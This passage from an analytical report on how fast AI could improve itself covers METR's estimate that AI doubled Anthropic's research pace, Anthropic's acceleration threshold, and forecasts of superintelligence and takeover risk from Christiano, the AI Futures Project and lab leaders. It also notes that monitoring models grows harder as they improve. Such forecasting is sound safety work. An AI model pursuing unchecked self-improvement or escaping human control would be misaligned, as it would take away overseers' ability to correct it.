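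Extra compute for experiments could have caused some of the acceleration instead. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for them, because their additional ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Compute for experiments is separate from the compute used to train final models, which METR ruled out as the cause.

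Under Greenblatt's weights, AI has to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of algorithmic progress through labour alone. If compute for experiments rises by the same factor as labour, beyond its usual growth, both need only double, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the effect. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by that figure would reduce AI's direct share to about 44 percent. Tadepalli puts it below 50 percent.

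Whether to credit AI with the extra compute depends on the question being asked. Anthropic may have bought the chips because AI made them more useful, in which case AI caused the whole increase. But a software-driven intelligence explosion has to run on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so extra compute could not contribute to it. Figures for Anthropic's experimental compute since 2024 would show how much extra compute contributed to the increase. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

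### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve. It includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, reaching the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more compute or other inputs, is the cause.

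The threshold does not require full automation, which was the focus of earlier arguments about safety at Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with vague questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the report omitted the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

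The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came with an updated threshold for automated AI research. METR reviewed that edition too, this time with access to a private version and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

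In the filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic first said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR's assessment appeared, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

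The policy treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one, so the statement's wording doesn't affect whether the threshold applies, but it does affect what the statement is evidence for. In the statement, Anthropic says it expects its own progress to become at least twice as fast, partly on the basis of models that outsiders have not seen. This doesn't confirm METR's central estimate for past progress, which is almost exactly at the threshold. Anthropic's expectation is informative, but it could be wrong.

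### What a doubling implies about takeoff

A doubling is far slower than a fast takeoff. It also happened before AI could replace human researchers, so takeoff as defined here has not begun. It matters mainly as evidence about when takeoff will start and whether progress will then keep accelerating.

Davidson (2026) separates these two questions in *Updates from METR report*. He moves strongly towards expecting an earlier start, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He moves only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, which depends on how strong the feedback loop is when compute is fixed.

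Davidson thinks the assessment mainly strengthens the case that more capable AI adds research labour, since a moderate rise in the capability index seems to have made researchers much more productive. He also thinks it rules out the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour adds almost nothing. But compute could still become a limit if research sped up further. Researchers could also stop finding algorithms that work only at large scale if training runs stopped growing.

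His conclusion about the compute bottleneck is weaker if Tadepalli is right. Labour may have remained useful because Anthropic gave its faster researchers more chips. Testing for a strict bottleneck would require knowing how progress changed when labour rose but experimental compute did not.

Some of the acceleration may also have occurred because progress was unusually easy during this period. Davidson mentions gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new training method like this can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. Davidson regards even this as mild evidence for an explosion, because a given amount of effort produced more progress than expected. That inference holds only if such opportunities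 keep appearing, and one successful method doesn't show that they will.

METR's comparison of one recent period with one earlier period is consistent with very different paths after a doubling of the pace. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will produce as much progress as six years did before. If it is two, four and eight times the old rate in successive years, they will produce 14 years' worth. If it is double for one more year and then returns to the old rate, they will produce four years' worth.

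Cotra's point about easy ideas explains why even holding progress at twice its old pace requires AI to keep improving as a research tool. Suppose r is 1 and research effort used to triple each year. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress then requires effort to grow ninefold each year, so AI has to provide an additional threefold increase every year. A one-time rise in productivity would speed up progress for a while, but the pace would gradually return to its old level as ideas got harder to find.

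So it matters if the doubled pace has really lasted for a year, because the uplift has probably been growing throughout. The rise in Anthropic's code output and the spread of AI-led work both suggest this growth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding, and a year is too short to rule out limits that appear only when AI does nearly all the work. Cotra's extrapolation, in which the speed-ups compound, reaches superintelligence within a year, but she calls it naive.

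Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. Many benchmarks use the same kind of checkable tasks that AI companies use for training. If Anthropic has become better at preparing models for these benchmarks, its index could rise twice as fast even if models' usefulness in open-ended research rose much less. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is uncertain how performance on them relates to broader abilities.

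Benchmarks can also understate progress. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum, so further improvements may barely register. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment and colleagues warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A more reliable test would compare successive models on research problems they weren't trained for, giving each model the same compute for experiments. If those results also improved at twice the old rate, tuning would no longer be a plausible explanation.

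## Insiders who expect a fast takeoff

Within two weeks of METR's assessment of Anthropic, several insiders had published forecasts that AI might become superhuman within about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence in 2027. Paul Christiano gives it a one-in-three chance by late 2027. Other prominent insiders have only called a fast takeoff possible. For example, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic signed a paper that describes an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility but includes no estimate of its probability.

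### Christiano's one-in-three chance

Christiano's forecast is surprising because he used to be the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI companies don't slow down. He meant AI much better than people at almost everything and powerful enough to overthrow a government. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers proceed at full speed. Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano stresses how uncertain the dates are.

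AI can't yet replace human AI researchers, so superintelligence by November 2027 would mean the whole takeoff happened within a year. So Christiano thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff if there is no slowdown.

His reason is the feedback loop in the growth model. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said that companies are automating AI development, which leads to "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor applied to AI R&D". He did not give a value of r for the forecast or estimate how much compute the extra labour would need. He was more explicit about the ceiling. According to Patel's summary, he argued that people might have very little chance of controlling or competing with an AI even if its developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre. On this view, a shortage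 of real-world data would not keep AI close to human level.

Christiano's one-year scenario is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2018, when he expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one year. At recent growth rates, output rises by only about 13 percent in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in November 2027 and world output doubled during 2028, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

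The scenario could still count as slow if the physical economy took years to catch up. Suppose output grew by 10 percent in 2028, 20 percent in 2029, 30 percent in 2030 and 50 percent in 2031. The economy would grow to about 2.6 times its original size over those four years without doubling in any one of them. The scenario would then meet the definition of a slow takeoff but contradict the argument behind it, which was that weaker AI would transform the economy before extremely powerful AI existed.

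So he has changed more than the dates. He now gives a one-in-three chance to an outcome that his 2018 argument made unlikely, though he never ruled it out. By Alexander's account, he used to give a fast takeoff about the same chance, but that figure covered fast takeoffs starting at any date, while the new one covers only those starting in the next year. His overall probability of a fast takeoff must therefore have risen, unless he thinks that nearly every later takeoff would be slow.

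Other parts of Christiano's view seem unchanged. Mowshowitz finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing. That is a fair comparison when it comes to the dangers. Christiano could also still believe that AI improves continuously, since a year of steep but unbroken improvement would be enough for his scenario.

### The AI Futures Project and its model

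The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that became known for *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. His co-author Eli Lifland says in the podcast episode AXRP's *50* (2026) that many people warned of an AI takeover but few had worked through how it would happen. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

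For most of 2026, the group thought progress was slower than the scenario had predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, had reached only 74.5 percent by mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent.

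At 65 percent of the pace, the scenario's 12-month takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal median estimates differed from this calculation, at about one year for Kokotajlo and about two for Lifland. Both count from when AI can do all the coding, which is earlier than the start of takeoff as defined here. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace from 65 percent to about 75 percent.

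The group's forecasts rely on a computer model of AI development, in which AI speeds up progress in two ways. AI agents write code alongside human engineers, which lets a company run more experiments on its chips. AI also contributes research taste, which determines how much the company learns from each experiment. Both lead to better algorithms, which combine with larger training runs to produce more capable AI. That AI writes better code and has better taste, and the cycle repeats.

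The first milestone in the model is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described a simple way to predict when it will arrive. They start with coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and subtract 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup. They then assume the remainder doubles at regular intervals.

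Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027. But those surveys are weak evidence of a trend, because the earlier one covered 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one covered a different group.

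The authors combined this method with two others, one based on METR's time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue, and then adjusted the results using their own judgement. The table shows when each author expected an automated coder, assuming development went as fast as was technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
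| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The speed of progress after that depends largely on research taste. The three forecasters estimated that a top researcher's taste is about four times as valuable as a median researcher's. They disagreed more about how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable. On the model's scale, where a higher number means a faster takeoff, Lifland estimated 2.3, Halstead about 2.7 and Kokotajlo 3.

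A revision in August also made the model's takeoff somewhat slower. It accounts for the fact that a company has to train an AI system before benefiting from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland shortens the takeoff that the model predicts, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead caps the takeoff at two, five or ten years in most simulations for the same reason. In a quarter of them he also sets a minimum of six months, because real research has more steps than the model does, and some may have to happen in sequence.

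### Why the group now expects 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment appeared, the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance of it before 2029.

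They read METR's report as evidence that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's own estimates, which imply that progress is twice as fast as before with AI and would be about 1.2 times as fast without it, a ratio of about 1.7.

The group had not expected this. In the August version of the model, fewer than 4 percent of simulations with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. AI's contribution to research had also been one of the measures furthest behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but the new estimate put it five months ahead.

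The authors then tried several ways to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
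| Davidson's simplified model, if a software-driven explosion occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring, so their dates may be too late. The agreement between the rows is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on recent data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate or the staff reports are too high, several of the dates are too early.

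The February date is the least reliable because it comes from only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The model had given that estimate less than a 4 percent chance, so the model itself may be wrong. If it is, the few matching simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. Relying on them makes sense only if the model is right and just its settings were uncertain. In a typical matching simulation, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Keeping only simulations that also showed a speed-up of just 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the predicted date later.

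The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But none of the evaluations that AI designed for METR were useful to its staff, and AI did badly when Epoch AI asked it to invent a training method. Performance on tasks with checkable answers may be a poor measure of the ability to choose a research direction.

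Lifland and colleagues admit their model was wrong. They looked for the cause in its settings and its structure, but call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would change the main result.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR said that a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not surprise it. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration in either case, AI alone would have made progress between 1.2 and 2.1 times as fast. If AI's direct share was only 44 percent, as the earlier calculation about experimental compute suggested, the figure would be about 1.3 even if the pace doubled. That is close to the 1.2 figure used for May, so the change since then would be much smaller.

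The speed of the revision is also a reason for caution, because a forecast that moves by years in three months could move back just as quickly. In August, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was January 2030. By November, he thought a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, would likely arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz, an independent writer, agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also says forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting faster progress.

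### From AI research to everything else

The group's forecast for takeoff speed depends on a second milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so anyone near the top of that range must think the two milestones will probably be less than a year apart. Kokotajlo is the clearest case. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent. His opponent, Ege Erdil, puts it at about 20 percent.

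Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence does not support this part of the forecast. In the group's model, the step from superhuman AI researcher to all-round expert is another milestone of AI research, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings the all-round expert closer. People with long timelines usually deny this because they think AI will still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the AI researchers are. METR measured progress towards automated AI research, but its report contains no evidence about what happens afterwards.

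This objection is sound. METR's report is a good reason to expect takeoff to start earlier, but it gives little reason to change a forecast that law, medicine and engineering will take another ten years. Lifland partly agrees. He has said that in the model, progress in data is implicitly proportional to progress in algorithms, and that modelling data separately would probably make timelines a bit longer.

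On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt illustrated how much a fast takeoff would have to achieve. He pointed out that slightly more than three years of progress separated GPT-4 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that five years would be more like the gap between GPT-3 and Mythos 5. To make that much progress in far less time, AI researchers would have to overcome steep diminishing returns, and their new algorithms would have to replace the gains that usually come from a very large increase in compute.

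### What leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, perhaps has better access to unreleased models than any other public forecaster. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki (2026) reports a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that AI can keep improving at its recent pace until recursive self-improvement begins. He expects jumps in capability over the next few years to be at least as large as those since 2023, and he expects AI to increasingly drive its own development.

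This claim is weaker than it first appears, because if the next three years bring a jump only as large as the last three did, progress will not have accelerated. Pachocki allows for larger jumps but does not estimate their size or the probability that years of progress will fit into months. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him as expecting recursive self-improvement within a few years. That is a reasonable reading, but it concerns when AI will drive its own development, not how fast progress will be once it does.

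Pachocki's view of compute also fits poorly with a software-driven explosion. He believes more compute drives AI progress, and that important new algorithms tend to come from people who have access to it. If so, progress would probably slow with a fixed stock of chips. But he also expects AI to improve the hardware, so he may have in mind a broader feedback loop that takes longer to complete. He doesn't say how quickly ideas get harder to find or where improvement would end.

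OpenAI's published figures give reason for caution about agents' research taste. Fortune (2026) reports that high-level planning is a minimal share of the work that OpenAI's researchers give to agents. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. Pachocki says that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than others. But he also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics and has chosen to focus on self-improvement and automated safety research instead. Agents' planning may improve faster than past trends suggest because the company is working on it directly.

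In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that the rate of progress would obviously be very different if AI let people do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. He raised this 10-fold or 120-fold acceleration only as a possibility. He also wrote, in a line quoted by TechRadar, that "the singularity happens bit by bit", which sounds much more gradual. Altman gave no odds, and the essay can be read as supporting either a fast takeoff or a gradual one.

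Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who helped develop its first reasoning models, has addressed the narrower question of whether many AI agents can work on one problem together. In *Noam Brown*, published in September 2026, Patel (2026) asked him about the system that solved a Millennium Prize problem with 10,000 agents in 88 hours. One agent running at the same speed would have needed about a century to do as much thinking. Brown said that a group of agents is less efficient than one agent that has all the group's knowledge, but that dividing the work avoids a very long wait.

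The system's success gives some support to the expectation that a large AI workforce would speed up research, and it weakens the worry that agents can't cooperate at scale. But Brown also said there isn't yet very good science on groups of this size. The result doesn't show how much of the century's worth of thinking was useful, or whether 100,000 agents would have finished much sooner. Agents working on mathematics also don't have to wait for training runs, as agents doing AI research often would.

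Anthropic's leaders have been more specific about dates than about speed. The company predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. The term comes from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei and means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Such AI could do the work of human AI researchers, so the prediction is mainly about when takeoff starts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but considers it unlikely to come true and too vague to test easily.

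Amodei's clearest statement about speed is still his forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which is about AI's effect on science rather than how fast AI itself improves. His 2026 appeal "We Must Pace the Frontier" shows that he considers the speed of AI development dangerous, but people can support slowing down without thinking a fast takeoff is likely, and the same applies to the employees' letter. Anthropic's stock market filing bears more directly on takeoff speed. According to Cotra, the company first said there that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, but that threshold is only a doubling of the pace.

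Lab leaders have a fairly good recent record of predicting when AI advances will arrive. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done well. This record is a reason to take the leaders' timelines seriously, but it is weak evidence of how well they judge takeoff, because people were still directing the research throughout those 18 months.

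### The joint paper

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is the closest thing to a shared position. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Clark, and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The "intelligence explosion" they describe would be a fast takeoff as defined here. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests it could happen, and that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

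The paper argues that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, and that if r stayed at its historical estimates, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But it stresses that this result comes from limited data and simplified models. It describes the evidence on compute as mixed. It lacks data on which tasks will resist automation, and has no direct evidence on slow steps such as training runs. It also notes that internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, so the loop depends on AI learning from other sources.

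They say that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Overall, they judge that there is "a coherent pathway to a software-driven intelligence explosion", though a coherent pathway can still be improbable. They also describe ways in which the consequences might be mild. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, and even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

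A statement with 22 authors can include only what all of them accept, so some may privately expect much more. Pachocki's essay from the same month sounds more confident. Clark seems to doubt AI's research taste most, since he sees little evidence so far of major new insights from AI. Davidson, another co-author, still considered an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" after reading METR's assessment, mainly because a compute shortage could become a problem later. The paper is strong evidence that senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic consider a fast takeoff plausible, but it can't show that any of them thinks one is likely.

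### What each forecast assumes

The table compares the assumptions behind these claims. A dash means that the forecaster left the assumption unstated when making the claim.

| Forecaster | Probability | Returns to research | Compute | Research taste | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | One in three within a year | More and better AI labour speeds up progress | – | – | AI trained in a data centre could still be beyond human control |
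| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% for AI better than top experts before 2028 | AI labour speeds up progress | Training runs delay the gains | AI's taste keeps improving | Skill in other fields follows from AI research |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | – | – | The main driver of progress | – | – |
| Altman, June 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amodei, 2024 essay | – | – | Enough for millions of copies | Better than a Nobel Prize winner's | Experiments, laws and physics limit what AI can do |
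| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | – | Probably no obstacle | Mixed evidence | AI sometimes predicts results better than experts | Not among the four main obstacles |

The two numerical forecasts, from Christiano and the AI Futures Project, both depend on AI researchers producing AI with skills far outside AI research. Neither forecast requires r to stay above 1 for long, because a few years' worth of progress might be enough, and a large jump in research labour could provide that even with diminishing returns. A shortage of compute or real-world data is a greater threat to both forecasts, since either shortage could stop progress before AI surpassed experts in most fields.

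Both forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Christiano thinks it pretty likely that people will need to slow the process in some way, and he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Pachocki writes that he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are that they can monitor their models, and monitoring is getting harder as the models improve. A takeoff could therefore be gradual even if these forecasters are right about the technology.

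## Researchers who expect a gradual takeoff

Most researchers who expect a gradual takeoff argue that AI's speed-up of AI research will stay modest, or that it will run out before AI is far beyond human ability. Few still deny that AI speeds up the research. A separate argument is that AI may improve quickly while the rest of the world changes slowly.

Some of these researchers are insiders. Ege Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and Richard Ngo used to work at OpenAI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, has no inside knowledge of OpenAI or Anthropic and says they may have made breakthroughs he hasn't heard about. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, and the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are outside critics.

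### Friction in the loop

Lambert accepts that AI systems already improve themselves. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, he argues that an intelligence explosion also requires the self-improvement loop to run without outside help, each generation of AI to bring a larger gain than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He expects this pattern to last for a few years but gives no probability. He thinks AI could still become able to replace most remote workers.

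Lambert borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Lambert also quotes a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. The patent figure, like other evidence that ideas get harder to find, doesn't show whether a growing AI workforce could make up for the added difficulty.

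Lambert also explains why progress can feel explosive when it isn't. Each new method brings quick gains that later flatten out, and the start of such a curve looks like an exponential. His examples are the larger models that led to GPT-4 in 2023, then reasoning models, and now AI assistance throughout the research process. If he is right, the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR estimates could be the steep part of another such curve. Several years of rising speed would be much harder to explain that way.

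### Research with a clear score

Lambert thinks one source of friction is that AI can automate only research with a narrow goal. He cites Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which AI agents run experiments to lower a model's prediction error, but a lower error doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to people. Post-training a general model is harder still, because improving one skill can damage others. Lambert thinks more than 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. An agent that raises one benchmark score at a time avoids most of this difficulty, whereas the best human researchers are good at making many ideas work together.

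Lambert has seen a similar promise fail. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many people were excited about AutoML, a field that tried to find better model designs and settings automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a related objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote that someone has to define a measure before AI can improve it. In her view, most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into measures that models can't game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. He also argues that improvements to learning methods tend to be general. Researchers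 invented the transformer to improve translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, but both proved useful far beyond those tasks.

Patel's examples show that a narrow test can lead to a general advance, but he chose them after they had succeeded. A researcher comparing new methods has to find out which gains will generalize, and some of Patel's tests would be expensive to run. He suggests testing whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. To compare ten training methods this way, a company would have to train ten new models on old text.

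Lambert's objection therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Prediction error is a good enough guide for making training cheaper, which is much of what the growth model depends on. The last 1 to 3 percent of performance matters most for a product with millions of users, and an AI that does research could be useful without it. The objection is stronger for choosing a research direction, because nobody has a quick and reliable way to test that choice.

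Wu also doubted that AI could easily automate the production of training data. Patel's answer draws on a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and found better ways to generate synthetic text. This work requires no expertise outside machine learning, so AI systems might soon do it too. The study looked at public pretraining datasets, so it is less relevant to later stages of training, for which companies often need specialists to design the tasks.

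### Thousands of agents on one problem

Lambert's second source of friction is that each extra agent adds less than the one before. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law from computer design, under which the steps that can't be split among workers limit the total speed-up.

Lambert says that moving from handwritten code to one coding agent is already a massive gain for a researcher, and that running three or four agents on different parts of a problem is still a large one. Some people can use 30 or 40 agents well, he says, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon, partly because similar models tend to propose similar solutions, a concern that Salvaggio shares.

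The best evidence against Lambert's view is the OpenAI system of 10,000 agents that solved a Millennium Prize problem. No person could have assigned work to that many agents by hand, so the human limit of a few hundred tasks a day is a poor guide to what AI can coordinate. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) says the interview with Noam Brown about the system made him appreciate how much short-term acceleration many agents could bring. But he distinguishes this from self-improvement. A company that runs more agents gets more work done, and can predict that gain fairly well, but its next model is better only if some of the work improves how the company trains it.

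A limit of this kind can still allow a fast takeoff. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Technologik, argues that when AI automates 95 percent of a process, the remaining 5 percent can limit the speed of the whole. That part might need taste, creativity or a committee's decision. By Amdahl's law, the process could still go 20 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress would take about 18 days.

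So the size of the part that is hard to automate matters much more than its existence. Lambert thinks it is large. He expects AI to soon make designing and testing experiments ten times as fast, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition, and he notes that much of science is communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards. If experiments take half of a researcher's time, making them ten times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

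That calculation holds only while people do the other half. Lambert's point about communication is weaker if AIs do the research and mostly communicate with one another, since they can exchange complete records of their work in seconds. His doubt about hypotheses doesn't depend on how fast people work, and the tests of research taste don't yet refute it.

### Money, chips and management

Lambert also expects company politics to slow the loop, because executives decide which teams get chips and which research to bet on. Agents have so far worked mostly on local improvements that cost less than a million dollars a day. He doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems and let them run whole research programmes alone. He calls this friction permanent but not substantial.

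In September he added a financial argument. He doubts that companies can afford to keep using the same share of compute for their own research as total compute grows, especially once they go public and investors examine the costs. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic couldn't buy a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year for 2027, even if part of him thought revenue might keep growing tenfold. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt if growth turned out to be fivefold or came a year late.

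Companies may care less about short-term sales than this suggests. The economics writer Noah Smith, in his introduction to Naam's 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reproduces a post about Brown's remarks on another podcast. According to the post, Brown said that OpenAI's top priority, by a wide margin, is building AI that can do AI research, ahead of making models that sell.

A software-driven explosion also doesn't require more chips, so a limit on new purchases wouldn't prevent one. The financial argument applies mainly to a takeoff that depends on more data centres and larger training runs. If an executive takes a week to approve a training run that lasts three months, the approval adds little delay. Approval would matter much more if companies deliberately slowed it down for safety.

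### Entirely new methods

Lambert divides the automation of research into eras. In his view, AI is now automating engineering and will next take over routine model research, such as choosing a model's settings. He sees no simple step after that, and the next gains might require thousands of agents working together or an original discovery comparable to reasoning models. He worries that AI will make companies extremely good at improving existing methods without producing new kinds of AI, such as systems that keep learning after training.

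*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* raises a similar doubt but also offers a good reply. If returns diminish within one family of methods, AI could get around the problem by helping to invent the next family. The essay predicts a version of this in the coming decade, starting with people and AI agents solving problems together that neither could solve alone.

This objection matters more the further AI has to go. Current methods and a large jump in research labour might compress several years of progress into one, but they might not produce AI far beyond human ability in most fields if that requires a way of learning that nobody has found. Lambert says that foundational AI breakthroughs based on imagination would change his mind. He would then expect self-improvement to be less predictable and to do more than sustain progress as costs rise exponentially.

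### Whether the alarm inside companies is evidence

Lambert partly attributes the recent alarm among company staff to culture. He describes the San Francisco AI scene as frantic and competitive, and says many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were already anxious a year earlier, before thousands of agents began doing useful work around them. He also recalls the safety debates of 2023 and 2024, when the main risks people warned about didn't appear when predicted. But he is very unsure how much of the alarm comes from culture and how much from results that only the companies have seen.

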